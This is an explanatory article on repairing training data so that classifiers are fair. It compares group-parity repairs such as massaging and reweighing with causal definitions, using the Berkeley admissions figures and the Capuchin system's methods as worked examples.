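# Repairing training data for fair classifiers: causal fairness and individual fairness compared with group parity

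## What is data repair for fairness, and what does group parity leave out?

Data repair for fairness means changing a set of records before a computer program learns from them, so that the program does not repeat unfair decisions in those records. The program, called a classifier, takes a description of a person and returns one of a few fixed answers, usually a favourable one (hire, lend, admit) or an unfavourable one. It learns from training data, a table with one row for each past case. Most columns hold features, such as education, occupation or postcode, and one holds the label, the answer that somebody gave at the time. Training finds a rule that reproduces the labels from the features as accurately as possible. If the people who gave the labels favoured men, an accurate rule will favour men too.

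The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as gender or race, on which the unfair treatment is based. Deleting its column from the data usually does not remove the unfairness. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon began building a system in 2014 to score job applicants, using ten years of its own recruiting records. By 2015 the team had found that the system favoured men. Amazon edited it to ignore gender but could not rule out that gender was still affecting the scores indirectly, and abandoned the project in 2017.

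The other routes are proxies, features that carry information about the sensitive attribute. Words on a CV can reveal gender, and answers to a personality test can reveal a disability. A postcode can reveal ethnicity where one group makes up most of a neighbourhood. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) notes that this is why the United States outlawed redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole districts.

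The effect of deleting the sensitive column on the gap between groups varies a good deal between datasets. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees (classifiers that ask a sequence of questions about the features) with and without the column, and measured the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. On US census data, where the task was to predict high income, the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. On the Dutch census of 2001, deleting the column roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

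### Where repair sits

Engineers who want a fairer classifier can change the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished classifier's outputs. *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives examples of the last two. The algorithm that builds a decision tree normally chooses each question by how well it separates the labels, and a fair variant also takes into account how much the question reduces discrimination. After training, engineers can instead change the score a person needs for a favourable decision, to shrink the gap between groups while losing little accuracy.

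*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes changing the data as flexible, because it does not depend on the modelling algorithm and an organisation can build it into the way it releases data. A statistics office could repair a table once and pass it to people whose models it will never see, whereas a change to the learning algorithm has to be redone for every application. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists 123 publications on methods that change the data.

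Any model can be trained on repaired data, but the repair does not guarantee fair predictions. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) points out that even perfectly unbiased training data can yield discriminatory predictions, because repair cannot remove bias that the algorithm itself introduces. Kamiran and Calders also found that the same repair removed more discrimination when the classifier was unstable, meaning sensitive to small changes in its training data. They tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a person by looking at the most similar past cases. As they raised the number of cases consulted from 1 to 19, the classifier became more stable and more accurate, but its predictions also became more discriminatory. A stable classifier tends to treat a few altered labels as noise.

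### Group parity and its formulas

Data repair needs a target, usually some form of group parity, which is an equality between statistics of two groups. In the formulas, S is the sensitive attribute, with S = 1 for the disadvantaged group and S = 0 for the other. Y is the recorded label and O is the classifier's decision, with 1 as the favourable value of each. The bar means "among those with".

Demographic parity asks that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

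P(O = 1 | S = 1) = P(O = 1 | S = 0)

American employment practice uses a looser version of group parity. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule," a selection process raises a suspicion of disparate impact (very unequal results from a process that looks neutral) when one group's selection rate is four fifths of the other's or less.

Conditional statistical parity asks for equal rates only among people who are alike on a chosen set of legitimate factors A, and it asks this for every value a that those factors can take:

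P(O = 1 | S = 1, A = a) = P(O = 1 | S = 0, A = a)

Equalised odds compares people who have the same recorded label, and so concerns the classifier's mistakes. For y = 0 and for y = 1:

P(O = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) = P(O = 1 | S = 0, Y = y)

The best-known dispute over this measure concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, give the figures ProPublica journalists computed for Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had marked 44.9 percent of African-Americans as high risk, against 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to mark 28.0 percent of African-Americans and 47.7 percent of white defendants as high risk.

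Equalised odds is a poor test of fairness when the labels may be biased. A classifier that copied every biased label would pass, because measured against those labels it would make no mistakes for either group. This is a large part of why the classic data repairs aim at demographic parity.

### The classic parity repairs

These methods date from 2009 to 2017, and the oldest of them changes labels. Kamiran and Calders call it massaging and explain it with ten invented job applicants, five men and five women, of whom four men and two women got the job. The gap is 80 percent minus 40 percent, or 40 points. Massaging turns some women's rejections into acceptances and the same number of men's acceptances into rejections, so that the total number of jobs stays fixed. The number of pairs to switch is

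M = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (number of applicants)

which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. To choose the pair, a preliminary classifier trained on the biased data scores everyone's chance of acceptance. The three rejected women score 40, 2 and 2 percent, and the four accepted men 69, 89, 98 and 98. Massaging relabels the woman at 40 and the man at 69, the two closest to the borderline, on the theory that changes there cost the least accuracy. Three of five in each group now have the job, and the real classifier trains on the altered table.

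Kamiran and Calders do not mention a side effect of the repair in their example. Their table also records ethnicity. Before the repair, five of the six native applicants and one of the four non-native applicants got the job. Massaging promotes a native woman and demotes a non-native man, so afterwards the sexes are at parity, but all six natives have jobs and none of the others do. Ten rows prove little about real data, but nothing in the method prevents this, and they list handling several sensitive attributes at once as an open problem.

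Reweighing, which they present as the less intrusive option, leaves every label unchanged and gives some records more weight than others. If sex and outcome were independent, accepted women's share of the records would be the share of women times the share of acceptances, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Their actual share is 0.2, so each accepted woman gets the weight 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The other weights are also the expected share divided by the observed share.

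| Group | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted table, both sexes have an acceptance rate of three in five. The method works with any classifier that can use weights, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on bias-mitigation methods. For classifiers that cannot, Kamiran and Calders duplicate and drop records until the four groups reach the right sizes.

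Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, kept the labels and changed the features. Their starting point is a test: try to predict the sensitive attribute from everything else in the table. They measure success by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on the two groups, for which blind guessing gives one half. They prove that if some rule gets this error down to 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that a classifier selects, then the features leave room for a breach of the 80 percent rule, and that the converse holds as well. The repair accordingly tries to make the groups indistinguishable. It finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces their score with the score at that rank in a common distribution:

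new score = F_A⁻¹(F_s(old score))

F_s turns a score into a rank within group s, and F_A⁻¹ turns a rank back into a score on the common scale. At each rank, the common score is the median of the groups' scores, which for two groups is the midpoint. In the paper's made-up example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution then has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both scores become 625. The order within each sex stays the same. A user worried about losing accuracy can repair the scores only partially. Half repair, for example, changes the man's 500 to 562.5.

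The method only works on features whose values can be ordered, so Feldman and colleagues dropped the other columns in their experiments. It also repairs each feature separately. If two features are correlated in one group but not in the other, the two together can still be used to predict group membership after the repair.

Calmon and colleagues turned the choice of changes into an optimisation problem. Their method looks for a randomised rule that maps each record's features and label (x, y) to new ones (x′, y′), and among all such rules it takes the one that keeps the overall distribution of the data closest to the original, subject to two limits:

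- For each group s, the new rate of favourable labels must be close to a target rate: | P(Y′ = 1 | S = s) / target − 1 | ≤ ε. The same limit applies to unfavourable labels.
- For each kind of person (s, x, y), the expected size of the change must stay within a budget c, according to a table of costs that the user supplies. Turning a very low credit score into a very high one can carry an infinite cost, which forbids it.

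The new element is the budget for each kind of person. Without it, replacing every record with a random draw from the whole population would solve the problem. The overall distribution would not change and the groups would have identical rates, but no applicant's record would have anything to do with that applicant. The budget can conflict with the limit on group differences, so that no rule satisfies both. The method has to transform the features of new applicants as well as old records, which makes it less convenient than repairing a table once and handing it over.

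### What the Berkeley admissions show

Each of these methods aims to remove a difference in rates. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are the standard example of how this can go wrong. Berkeley admitted 44.3 percent of the men who applied and 34.6 percent of the women. But departments made the decisions, and women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments, the figures slightly favored women.

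Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, work through the six largest majors:

| Major | Applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 6% | 7% |

Across these six majors, about 44 percent of men and 30 percent of women were admitted. But men and women applied to different majors. Women made up 108 of the 933 applicants to major A and 593 of the 918 applicants to major C. Freedman and colleagues remove the effect of this difference by averaging the admission rates for each sex across majors, weighting each major by its total number of applicants. The weighted averages are 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

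Berkeley had 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, with a gap of 9.7 points between their admission rates. Using the formula for M, massaging would change about 280 women's rejections to admissions and about 280 men's admissions to rejections. A classifier trained on the result would learn to favour women in departments that had not been favouring men.

The figures do not rule out unfairness at Berkeley. They do not measure applicants' qualifications or explain why women avoided the departments with room to spare, which may have been unwelcoming. But a gap in overall admission rates does not establish that the people deciding admissions treated men and women differently.

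Equal rates also do not show that a decision process treated the groups alike. Salimi and colleagues construct an example of a college with two departments. One admits 80 percent of its male applicants and 20 percent of its female applicants, and the other does the reverse. If a fifth of the men and four fifths of the women apply to the first department and the rest apply to the second, the college admits 32 percent of each sex. It satisfies demographic parity exactly, even though both departments discriminate.

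The inventors of parity repair knew of this difficulty. Kamiran and Calders concede that their constraint is often "too strong", and give the example of an insurer that rejects more men than women because more men have had several accidents. In the conference version of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon and colleagues suggest avoiding Simpson's paradox by accounting for the department people applied to, but they leave this to future work.

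### Independence, graphs and interventions

Taking it up requires three tools, and the Berkeley case serves to introduce them.

Two attributes are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any information about the other. At Berkeley, gender alone gave some information about an applicant's chances. If every department had admitted men and women at the same rate, gender would have given no further information once the department was known. This is written P(O = 1 | S, D) = P(O = 1 | D), where D is the department, or O ⊥ S | D for short. The parity definitions all take this form. Demographic parity is O ⊥ S, with nothing held fixed, conditional statistical parity is O ⊥ S | A, and equalised odds is O ⊥ S | Y.

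A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to those it directly affects, in which the arrows never form a loop. Salimi and colleagues draw one for a simplified admissions process. Gender affects which department people apply to and what hobbies they have. Hobbies also affect the choice of department, since a mathematics department may attract chess players. Department and hobbies both affect the outcome. The admissions office does not see applicants' gender, so no arrow runs directly from gender to outcome. This implies that the outcome is independent of gender once department and hobbies are known. Gender still affects the outcome along three paths: through department alone, through hobbies alone, and through hobbies that in turn affect the choice of department. Many people would accept the influence through department but object to an office that rejects women for not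 playing chess. A single figure for the gap in outcomes between the sexes combines the effects of all three paths.

An intervention sets an attribute to a value from outside, whatever would otherwise have determined it. The notation is do(D = cs), for placing every applicant in computer science, and on the graph it amounts to erasing the arrows that point into D. Merely observing who applied to computer science is different, because those people differ from everyone else. With h standing for an applicant's hobby:

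P(O = 1 | D = cs) = Σ_h P(O = 1 | cs, h) × P(h | cs)

P(O = 1 | do(D = cs)) = Σ_h P(O = 1 | cs, h) × P(h)

Suppose that half of all applicants play chess, and that 80 percent of those who choose computer science play chess. Suppose also that the computer science department admits 60 percent of players and 20 percent of others. The observed admission rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52 percent. If everyone had to apply there, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 percent.

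Data alone does not always determine what an intervention would do. Salimi and colleagues give an example with two cases. In the first, Z is a coin toss whose result is copied to X and then from X to Y, so forcing X to 0 always makes Y equal 0. In the second, Y is the coin toss, copied to X and then from X to Z, so forcing X to 0 leaves Y a fair coin. Both cases produce the same records, three zeros half the time and three ones the other half, and differ only in the direction of causation. A repair with a causal aim therefore needs some information from outside the data, and deciding how little to require is a large part of designing it.

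Causal fairness and individual fairness are alternative aims to group parity. Causal repair removes the sensitive attribute's influence on the decision, except where it passes through attributes that a user has declared admissible, such as the choice of department. Salimi and colleagues call this condition justifiable fairness. Individual-fairness repair gives the same label to people who are similar by some stated measure, rather than comparing groups.

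## How can a user state which attributes may influence a decision?

In *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of *Capuchin*, the user divides the attributes other than the sensitive attribute and the decision into admissible ones, which may pass on the sensitive attribute's influence, and inadmissible ones, which may not. In practice the user lists only the admissible attributes, and the rest are inadmissible by default. For Berkeley, a user might list only the choice of department, which would make hobbies inadmissible.

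An attribute can be admissible even if the sensitive attribute influences it. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) gives the example of a construction company that selects for strength. Gender affects strength, but the job requires strength. An accountancy firm could not justify the same test. The data cannot determine which attributes are admissible. Salimi and colleagues say that users have to make this division, and that it expresses social norms.

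### From the list to a definition

The basic definition is K-fairness. K is any set of attributes that leaves out the sensitive attribute S and the decision O. Fix the attributes in K by intervention at some values k, then set S to each of its values, also by intervention. The process is K-fair if the chance of every decision o is the same for both values of S, whatever k is:

P(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k))

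The intervention holds K fixed, so any difference in this comparison must come from influence that does not pass through K.

Setting S by intervention matters when something else affects S. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives an invented example in which the sensitive attribute is a criminal record. Half the applicants are men, and 99 percent of the men have a record, compared with 1 percent of the women. The employer hires 6 percent of men with a record and 20 percent of men without one. For women, the rates are 1 percent and 5 percent. Overall, the employer hires 5.95 percent of people with a record and 5.15 percent of people without one, so a record seems to make almost no difference. If applicants received their records at random, the rates would be 3.5 percent and 12.5 percent. The raw comparison hides the employer's preference for applicants without records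 because nearly everyone with a record is a man, and the employer also prefers men. In the admissions graph, nothing else affects gender, so do(S = s) gives the same result as observing S = s.

A process can be K-fair for one K and not for another. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college where half of the applicants are qualified, and where men and women each split evenly between two departments. Department A admits only qualified men, and department B admits only qualified women. If K is empty, the college passes because the admission rate is one quarter for both men and women. (The paper gives one half for each sex, but only half of the applicants are qualified, and only half of those applied to a department that admits their sex.) If K contains the department, the college fails because department A would admit half of all men and no women.

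Interventional fairness is therefore defined as K-fairness for every K. This definition rules out the college, but it also rules out much else, including Berkeley, because the formula with K empty includes the influence of gender through the choice of department.

Justifiable fairness is the practical version of interventional fairness. It requires K-fairness only for sets K that contain all the admissible attributes. It excludes sets that omit an admissible attribute because they would let permitted influence into the comparison. If the user declares no attributes admissible, justifiable fairness is the same as interventional fairness.

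In the simplified admissions graph of the previous section, gender reaches the outcome only through department and hobbies. If only department is admissible, justifiable fairness requires checking two sets of attributes. Fixing department and hobbies together blocks every route from gender to the outcome, so the process passes that check. Fixing department alone leaves the route through hobbies open, so the process is not justifiably fair, though it would be if the office ignored hobbies.

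The terminology has changed slightly since 2019. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* uses "interventional fairness" for a definition that includes admissible attributes. Two papers on data repair, *CausalPre* (2025) and *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026), keep the term "justifiable fairness" and its original definition.

### Reading the answer off a graph

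With ten inadmissible attributes, there are 1,024 sets K to check, each at every combination of values. A user who has the causal graph can avoid these checks. Salimi and colleagues prove that a process is justifiably fair if every directed path (a route that follows the arrows forwards) from the sensitive attribute to the decision passes through an admissible attribute.

This holds because every path from S to O passes through an admissible attribute, and intervening on K removes the arrows into those attributes. With no path left, changing S cannot change O.

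Conversely, if a process is justifiably fair, no path from S to O avoids the admissible attributes, provided that the probabilities are faithful to the graph. Faithfulness means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Without it, an arrow could have no visible effect on any probability, for example because two influences cancel exactly. To prove the converse, Salimi and colleagues take a path that avoids the admissible attributes and let K be everything not on it. Intervening on K leaves a single chain from S to O, and faithfulness then guarantees that S affects O.

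The assumption that influences never cancel exactly can fail when somebody designs a predictor. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) point out that cancellation arises naturally in this case, since the designer may choose the weights to produce it. The paper also gives an earlier form of the graph criterion. It calls an attribute "resolving" if the user accepts the sensitive attribute's influence on it, and defines "unresolved discrimination" as a directed path from the sensitive attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving attribute.

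### Two colleges with equal admission rates

Salimi and colleagues test the definition on two invented colleges, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants:

| | Department A | Department B | Whole college |
|---|---|---|---|
| College I, men admitted | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 100 |
| College I, women admitted | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 100 |
| College II, men admitted | 10 of 10 | 40 of 90 | 50 of 100 |
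| College II, women admitted | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

College I, from the previous section, satisfies demographic parity although both its departments discriminate. The departments select on hobbies, and hobbies match gender exactly. If every applicant had to apply to department A, it would admit 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. The college is therefore not K-fair when K contains only the department, so it is not justifiably fair if department is the admissible attribute.

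College II admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. Yet department A admits all ten of its male applicants and 40 of its 50 female applicants (80 percent), while department B admits 44 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. Men have higher admission rates in both departments because a larger share of the men who applied to each were qualified. Both gender and qualifications affect the choice of department, so the men and women who apply to the same department differ in their qualifications even though men and women overall do not.

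This difference disappears if we intervene on the choice of department. If all 200 applicants had to apply to department A, it would admit the 50 qualified men and the 50 qualified women. The same holds for department B. Fixing qualifications as well changes nothing, since qualified applicants get in whatever their gender, so College II is justifiably fair.

| Definition | College I (discriminates) | College II (does not) |
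|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | satisfied | satisfied |
| Conditional statistical parity, given department | violated | violated |
| Proxy fairness, with gender as its own proxy | satisfied | satisfied |
| Justifiable fairness, with department admissible | violated | satisfied |

Proxy fairness, explained below, requires only that setting everyone's gender by intervention would not change the overall admission rate here. Of the definitions in the table, only justifiable fairness classifies both colleges correctly. Interventional fairness would too, because gender has no effect on College II's decisions. The two definitions give different results only in a case like Berkeley, where gender affects the outcome through a permitted route.

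The counts for College II do not prove that it is fair. The table could look the same if department A had rejected a fifth of its female applicants because they were women, and department B had discriminated to a similar degree. Judging the college fair depends on knowing that qualifications affect where people apply.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even when the user has named the resolving attributes, no test computed from the data alone can always determine whether the most accurate predictor contains unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two processes that generate identical data. In the first, group membership affects a feature X₁, and X₁ determines the chances of a favourable label. In the second, group membership affects the label, the label affects a different feature X₂, and X₁ is X₂ plus one point for members of one group and minus one point for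 members of the other. The most accurate predictor ranks people by X₁ in both cases. If X₁ is a resolving attribute, this ranking is acceptable in the first process, but in the second it amounts to adding points for group membership.

Salimi and colleagues avoid this problem by repairing the training data to meet a condition, instead of testing the definition directly. The condition guarantees justifiable fairness in any classifier that follows the data closely, and it requires the user's list but no graph.

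### What the earlier causal definitions ask the user to know

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) examines nineteen causal definitions of fairness. Salimi and colleagues set out to improve on three of them, all from 2017, mainly because those three require the user to know more about how the data was generated.

Counterfactual fairness requires the most. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have had the same chances of going either way had that person belonged to another group. Let X be the person's recorded attributes and U the background causes that nobody recorded. The condition is

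P(O_{S←s}(U) = o | X = x, S = s) = P(O_{S←s′}(U) = o | X = x, S = s)

where O_{S←s′} is the decision that would have followed if S had been s′. Both sides describe the same person. To compute them, one infers from the record what the person's background causes probably were, changes S, and works out what would have followed from the same background causes.

One of their examples concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple numerical version, a person's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to that race. An insurer who sets prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race. If the insurer subtracts 1 from their liking for red, it recovers everyone's aggression exactly, and each driver pays what they would have paid if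 they were of another race. Here the insurer has to use race to be counterfactually fair.

The corrected price is not interventionally fair, because if K contains colour and the liking for red is fixed at 3, members of the race pay for an aggression of 2 and everyone else pays for an aggression of 3. Kusner and colleagues discuss this kind of gap and do not consider it unfair, because it comes from comparing different people with the same recorded attributes. In this example, two drivers of different races with equally red cars are not equally aggressive. Whether the insurer treats them unfairly depends on whether we should compare two people with the same record or compare one person with a hypothetical version of the same person. The second comparison is closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but it only works if the equation for colour is correct.

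Such equations are hard to defend. Kusner and colleagues say themselves that they are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They describe three levels of assumption:

- At the weakest level, the user only needs to know which attributes the sensitive attribute does not affect, and builds the classifier from those.
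- At the middle level, the user assumes that certain hidden causes exist and estimates them from the data.
- At the strongest level, the user writes full equations, for instance that each score is the sum of a group effect and an independent remainder, and builds the classifier from the remainders.

They tried the three levels of assumptions on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They believed race and sex affected both the scores and the earlier grades, so the weakest level left no variables to predict from. At the middle level, where they assumed a hidden variable called knowledge, the typical prediction error was 0.929. It was 0.918 at the strongest level, and 0.873 for a model that used every variable, including race and sex. The loss of accuracy is modest and the stronger assumptions reduce it, but there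 is no way to confirm from the data that the assumptions are true.

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form also doesn't allow for admissible attributes. Under it, Berkeley's departments could not differ in how selective they are if this affected women more. Kusner and colleagues add a variant that lets a protected attribute such as sex affect the decision through chosen routes, such as the choice of department.

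Proxy fairness starts from a practical difficulty. It is hard to say what it would mean to intervene on somebody's race, but easy to change the name on an application. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore ask the user to name proxies, which are attributes that the sensitive attribute affects and that should not sway the decision, such as a name or the language spoken at home. A predictor is fair if setting the proxy P to any value gives the same distribution of decisions:

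P(O | do(P = p)) = P(O | do(P = p′))

When the user names proxies, any influence of the sensitive attribute is acceptable unless it goes through one of them, so a forgotten proxy goes unchecked. Justifiable fairness has the opposite default. The user lists the admissible attributes, and forgetting one makes the definition stricter.

To remove a proxy's influence, the user needs a causal graph and the equations relating its variables. Suppose a feature X depends on the sensitive attribute, on the proxy P with weight β, and on other causes, and the predictor is a weighted sum of P and X. The proxy then affects the decision both directly and through X. Giving P a weight of −β for each unit of weight on X cancels the two effects and leaves a predictor based on X − βP. But an ordinary regression of X on P does not recover β, because the sensitive attribute affects both and inflates or shrinks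 the estimate. Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments and list the need for a valid causal graph as a limitation.

Salimi and colleagues object that proxy fairness misses discrimination that balances out. Proxy fairness holds in College I and also in the college where one department admits only men and the other only women.

Path-specific fairness lets the user specify most precisely which influences are allowed. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along certain paths in the causal graph. The user supplies the graph, a list of the unfair paths, and the range within which the effect must stay. In their example of a construction firm, gender may affect hiring through a strength test, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has. To measure the effect along one path, they consider what would happen if the sensitive attribute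 took one value along that path and another value along all others. For the direct path, they ask how the firm would have treated a woman had she been a man with the same test results and number of children.

They applied the method to the COMPAS data from Broward County, treating race's influence through prior convictions as fair and its direct effect as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to African-American multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding this figure between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 percent to 66.4 percent. Dropping race from the model instead lowered accuracy to 64.0 percent.

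Listing paths lets a user express judgements that listing attributes does not. In the admissions graph, a user may accept that men and women choose different departments but object to hobbies influencing that choice. The user can exclude the path through hobbies and permit the other only by listing paths, because declaring department an admissible attribute permits both and leaving it inadmissible permits neither.

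However, the data often do not determine the effect along a path, especially when an unrecorded cause affects both the outcome and an attribute on the path to it. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing cause, or controlling a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be computed, provided the extra paths do not have an opposite effect. If neither is possible, they would use upper and lower bounds on the effect, where these exist. They reject deleting arrows from the causal graph until the effect can be computed, because the result would be fair only in a model that the user does not believe. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that their own experiment on census data does not meet the conditions that guarantee the effect can be computed.

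A list of admissible attributes is cruder than a set of paths or equations, but it is the only one of these inputs that an admissions officer or a lawyer could plausibly write down and defend without a statistician's help. [The list may still be wrong](#).

### A coin that decides whom to favour

Justifiable fairness does not guarantee fairness to each person, as an example from Salimi and colleagues shows. A college records only gender and outcome. It tosses a fair coin for each applicant and does not record the result. It admits a man if the coin lands heads and a woman if it lands tails.

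No other attributes are recorded, so the only K to check is the empty set. Half of all men and half of all women get in, so the process is interventionally fair. Yet every applicant would have had the opposite result if their gender had been different.

The graph for this college has an arrow directly from gender to outcome, so it does not meet the graph criterion. But the arrow has no visible effect on the probabilities, so faithfulness fails and the converse does not apply. Somebody who knew how the college worked would see the problem, but it does not show in the records. If the college had recorded the coin, K could include it, and the process would not count as fair because on heads the college would admit all men and no women.

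Kusner and colleagues had warned of this weakness in definitions based on average effects, which can hide strong discrimination against half of the people and in favour of the other half. But Salimi and colleagues show that the coin process also satisfies counterfactual fairness. The record contains no information about the coin, so the chance of admission is one half under either gender. They add that a stricter version of counterfactual fairness also misses the problem, and that Kusner's group has confirmed their observation. This seems to conflict with the stricter formula in Kusner and colleagues' supplement, which requires the decisions under the two genders to be equal with probability 1. The coin process fails that requirement because its decisions under the two genders are never equal.

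Somebody who has only data cannot test the stricter formula, though, because nobody observes the same applicant as both a man and a woman. Salimi and colleagues argue that interventional fairness is the strongest definition that captures discrimination between groups and can still be tested with data. The coin is artificial, but an office that assigns applications at random to reviewers, some of whom favour men and some women, would behave in much the same way. If the office records who reviewed each application, K can include the reviewer and the bias shows up.

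## How is a dataset changed so that only permitted attributes matter?

Checking justifiable fairness from its definition takes a causal graph, which users rarely have. Salimi and colleagues prove that a condition on the training data is enough. If A stands for the admissible attributes and I for the inadmissible ones, the label Y must be independent of S and I given A:

Y ⊥ S, I | A

If department is the only admissible attribute in a college's records, this means that each department's admission rate is the same for every combination of gender and hobbies. When the condition holds, any reasonable classifier that has all the admissible attributes among its features is justifiably fair. A reasonable classifier is one that follows its training data closely, so that for every description x of a person, its decision O satisfies

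P(O = 1 | X = x) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The result needs no graph of the college because it concerns the classifier, whose output can depend only on the features it receives. Under the condition, the chance of a favourable label varies only with A, so the output of a classifier that follows the labels does too. Changing S while the admissible attributes stay fixed therefore cannot change the decision, as justifiable fairness requires.

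The paper's formal statement omits S from the independence condition, though a later passage includes it. S must be included if the classifier receives it as a feature. Otherwise the labels could still differ between men and women from the same department with the same hobbies, and the classifier would learn that difference.

Most classifiers do not literally meet the definition of "reasonable". If a college admitted 71 percent of a certain kind of applicant, a typical classifier will admit all such applicants, not a random 71 percent of them. The conclusion still holds, because a decision computed from a probability that depends only on A also depends only on A. But small errors in the repair then matter more. If the repaired data gives men a 51 percent chance of admission and otherwise identical women a 49 percent chance, a classifier that admits everyone above 50 percent will admit all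 of the men and none of the women.

The condition is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. College II of the previous section, which admits exactly its qualified applicants, is justifiably fair. Suppose its records include qualifications, but the user lists only department as admissible. The condition then fails, because admission within each department depends entirely on qualifications. Repairing the data would do harm, because the simplest repair would ignore qualifications. It would give every applicant to department A, which admitted 50 of 60, an 83 percent chance of admission, and every applicant to department B, which admitted 50 of 140, a 36 percent chance. If the user also lists qualifications as admissible, the data meets the condition and needs no repair.

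Database managers already enforce rules on their tables, such as requiring every order to belong to a customer. Salimi and colleagues propose treating fairness as another such rule. The people who manage a college's data cannot intervene on the causes of its decisions, but they can change the records until the independence holds.

### Three repairs of eight records

Capuchin, the system that Salimi and colleagues built, offers three ways to do this. Their paper illustrates them with eight records whose values are plain letters. In admissions terms, the records could be these, with department admissible and chess inadmissible:

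| Department | Plays chess | Outcome | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | yes | admitted | 3 |
| Chemistry | yes | rejected | 2 |
| Chemistry | no | admitted | 2 |
| Drama | no | rejected | 1 |

Chemistry admitted three of its five applicants who play chess and both of those who don't, so admission depends on chess even within the department. Drama has only one applicant, too few to show any dependence, so only chemistry needs repair.

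Independent coupling replaces the counts in each department with the counts one would expect if hobby and outcome were unrelated:

new count = (records with that hobby) × (records with that outcome) / (all records in the department)

Chemistry has five players and two others, and it admitted five of these seven applicants. The new count of admitted players is 5 × 5 / 7 = 3.57. The same calculation gives 1.43 rejected players, 1.43 admitted others and 0.57 rejected others. Fractional counts work if the records carry weights, or if a program draws new records in these proportions. The department's overall admission rate is still five in seven, and it now applies to both groups. This method is reweighing, from the first section, applied separately within each department.

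Hobby and outcome are independent within a department exactly when its table of counts has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of every other. Matrix factorisation approximates the original table by the rank-one table with the smallest total squared difference from it. For chemistry, that table has counts of 3.2, 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8, with a squared difference of 1.00, compared with 1.31 for independent coupling. Independent coupling gives the closest rank-one table under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the distance between distributions.

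The two methods also differ in what they preserve. Factorisation changes chemistry's admission rate from five in seven to two in three, and changes the share of chess players by the same amount. Coupling changes neither. Salimi and colleagues consider this an advantage because their guarantee for new applicants assumes that each department has the same mix of people as in the repaired data.

### Adding and removing whole records

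The remaining method adds and deletes whole records, and tries to make as few changes as possible. It uses a rule from database theory called a multivalued dependency. Here, the rule requires that in each department, every hobby that occurs appears with every outcome that occurs. Chemistry breaks the rule because no non-player there was rejected. If one ignores how often each combination occurs, either adding "non-player, rejected" or deleting "non-player, admitted" is enough to fix this.

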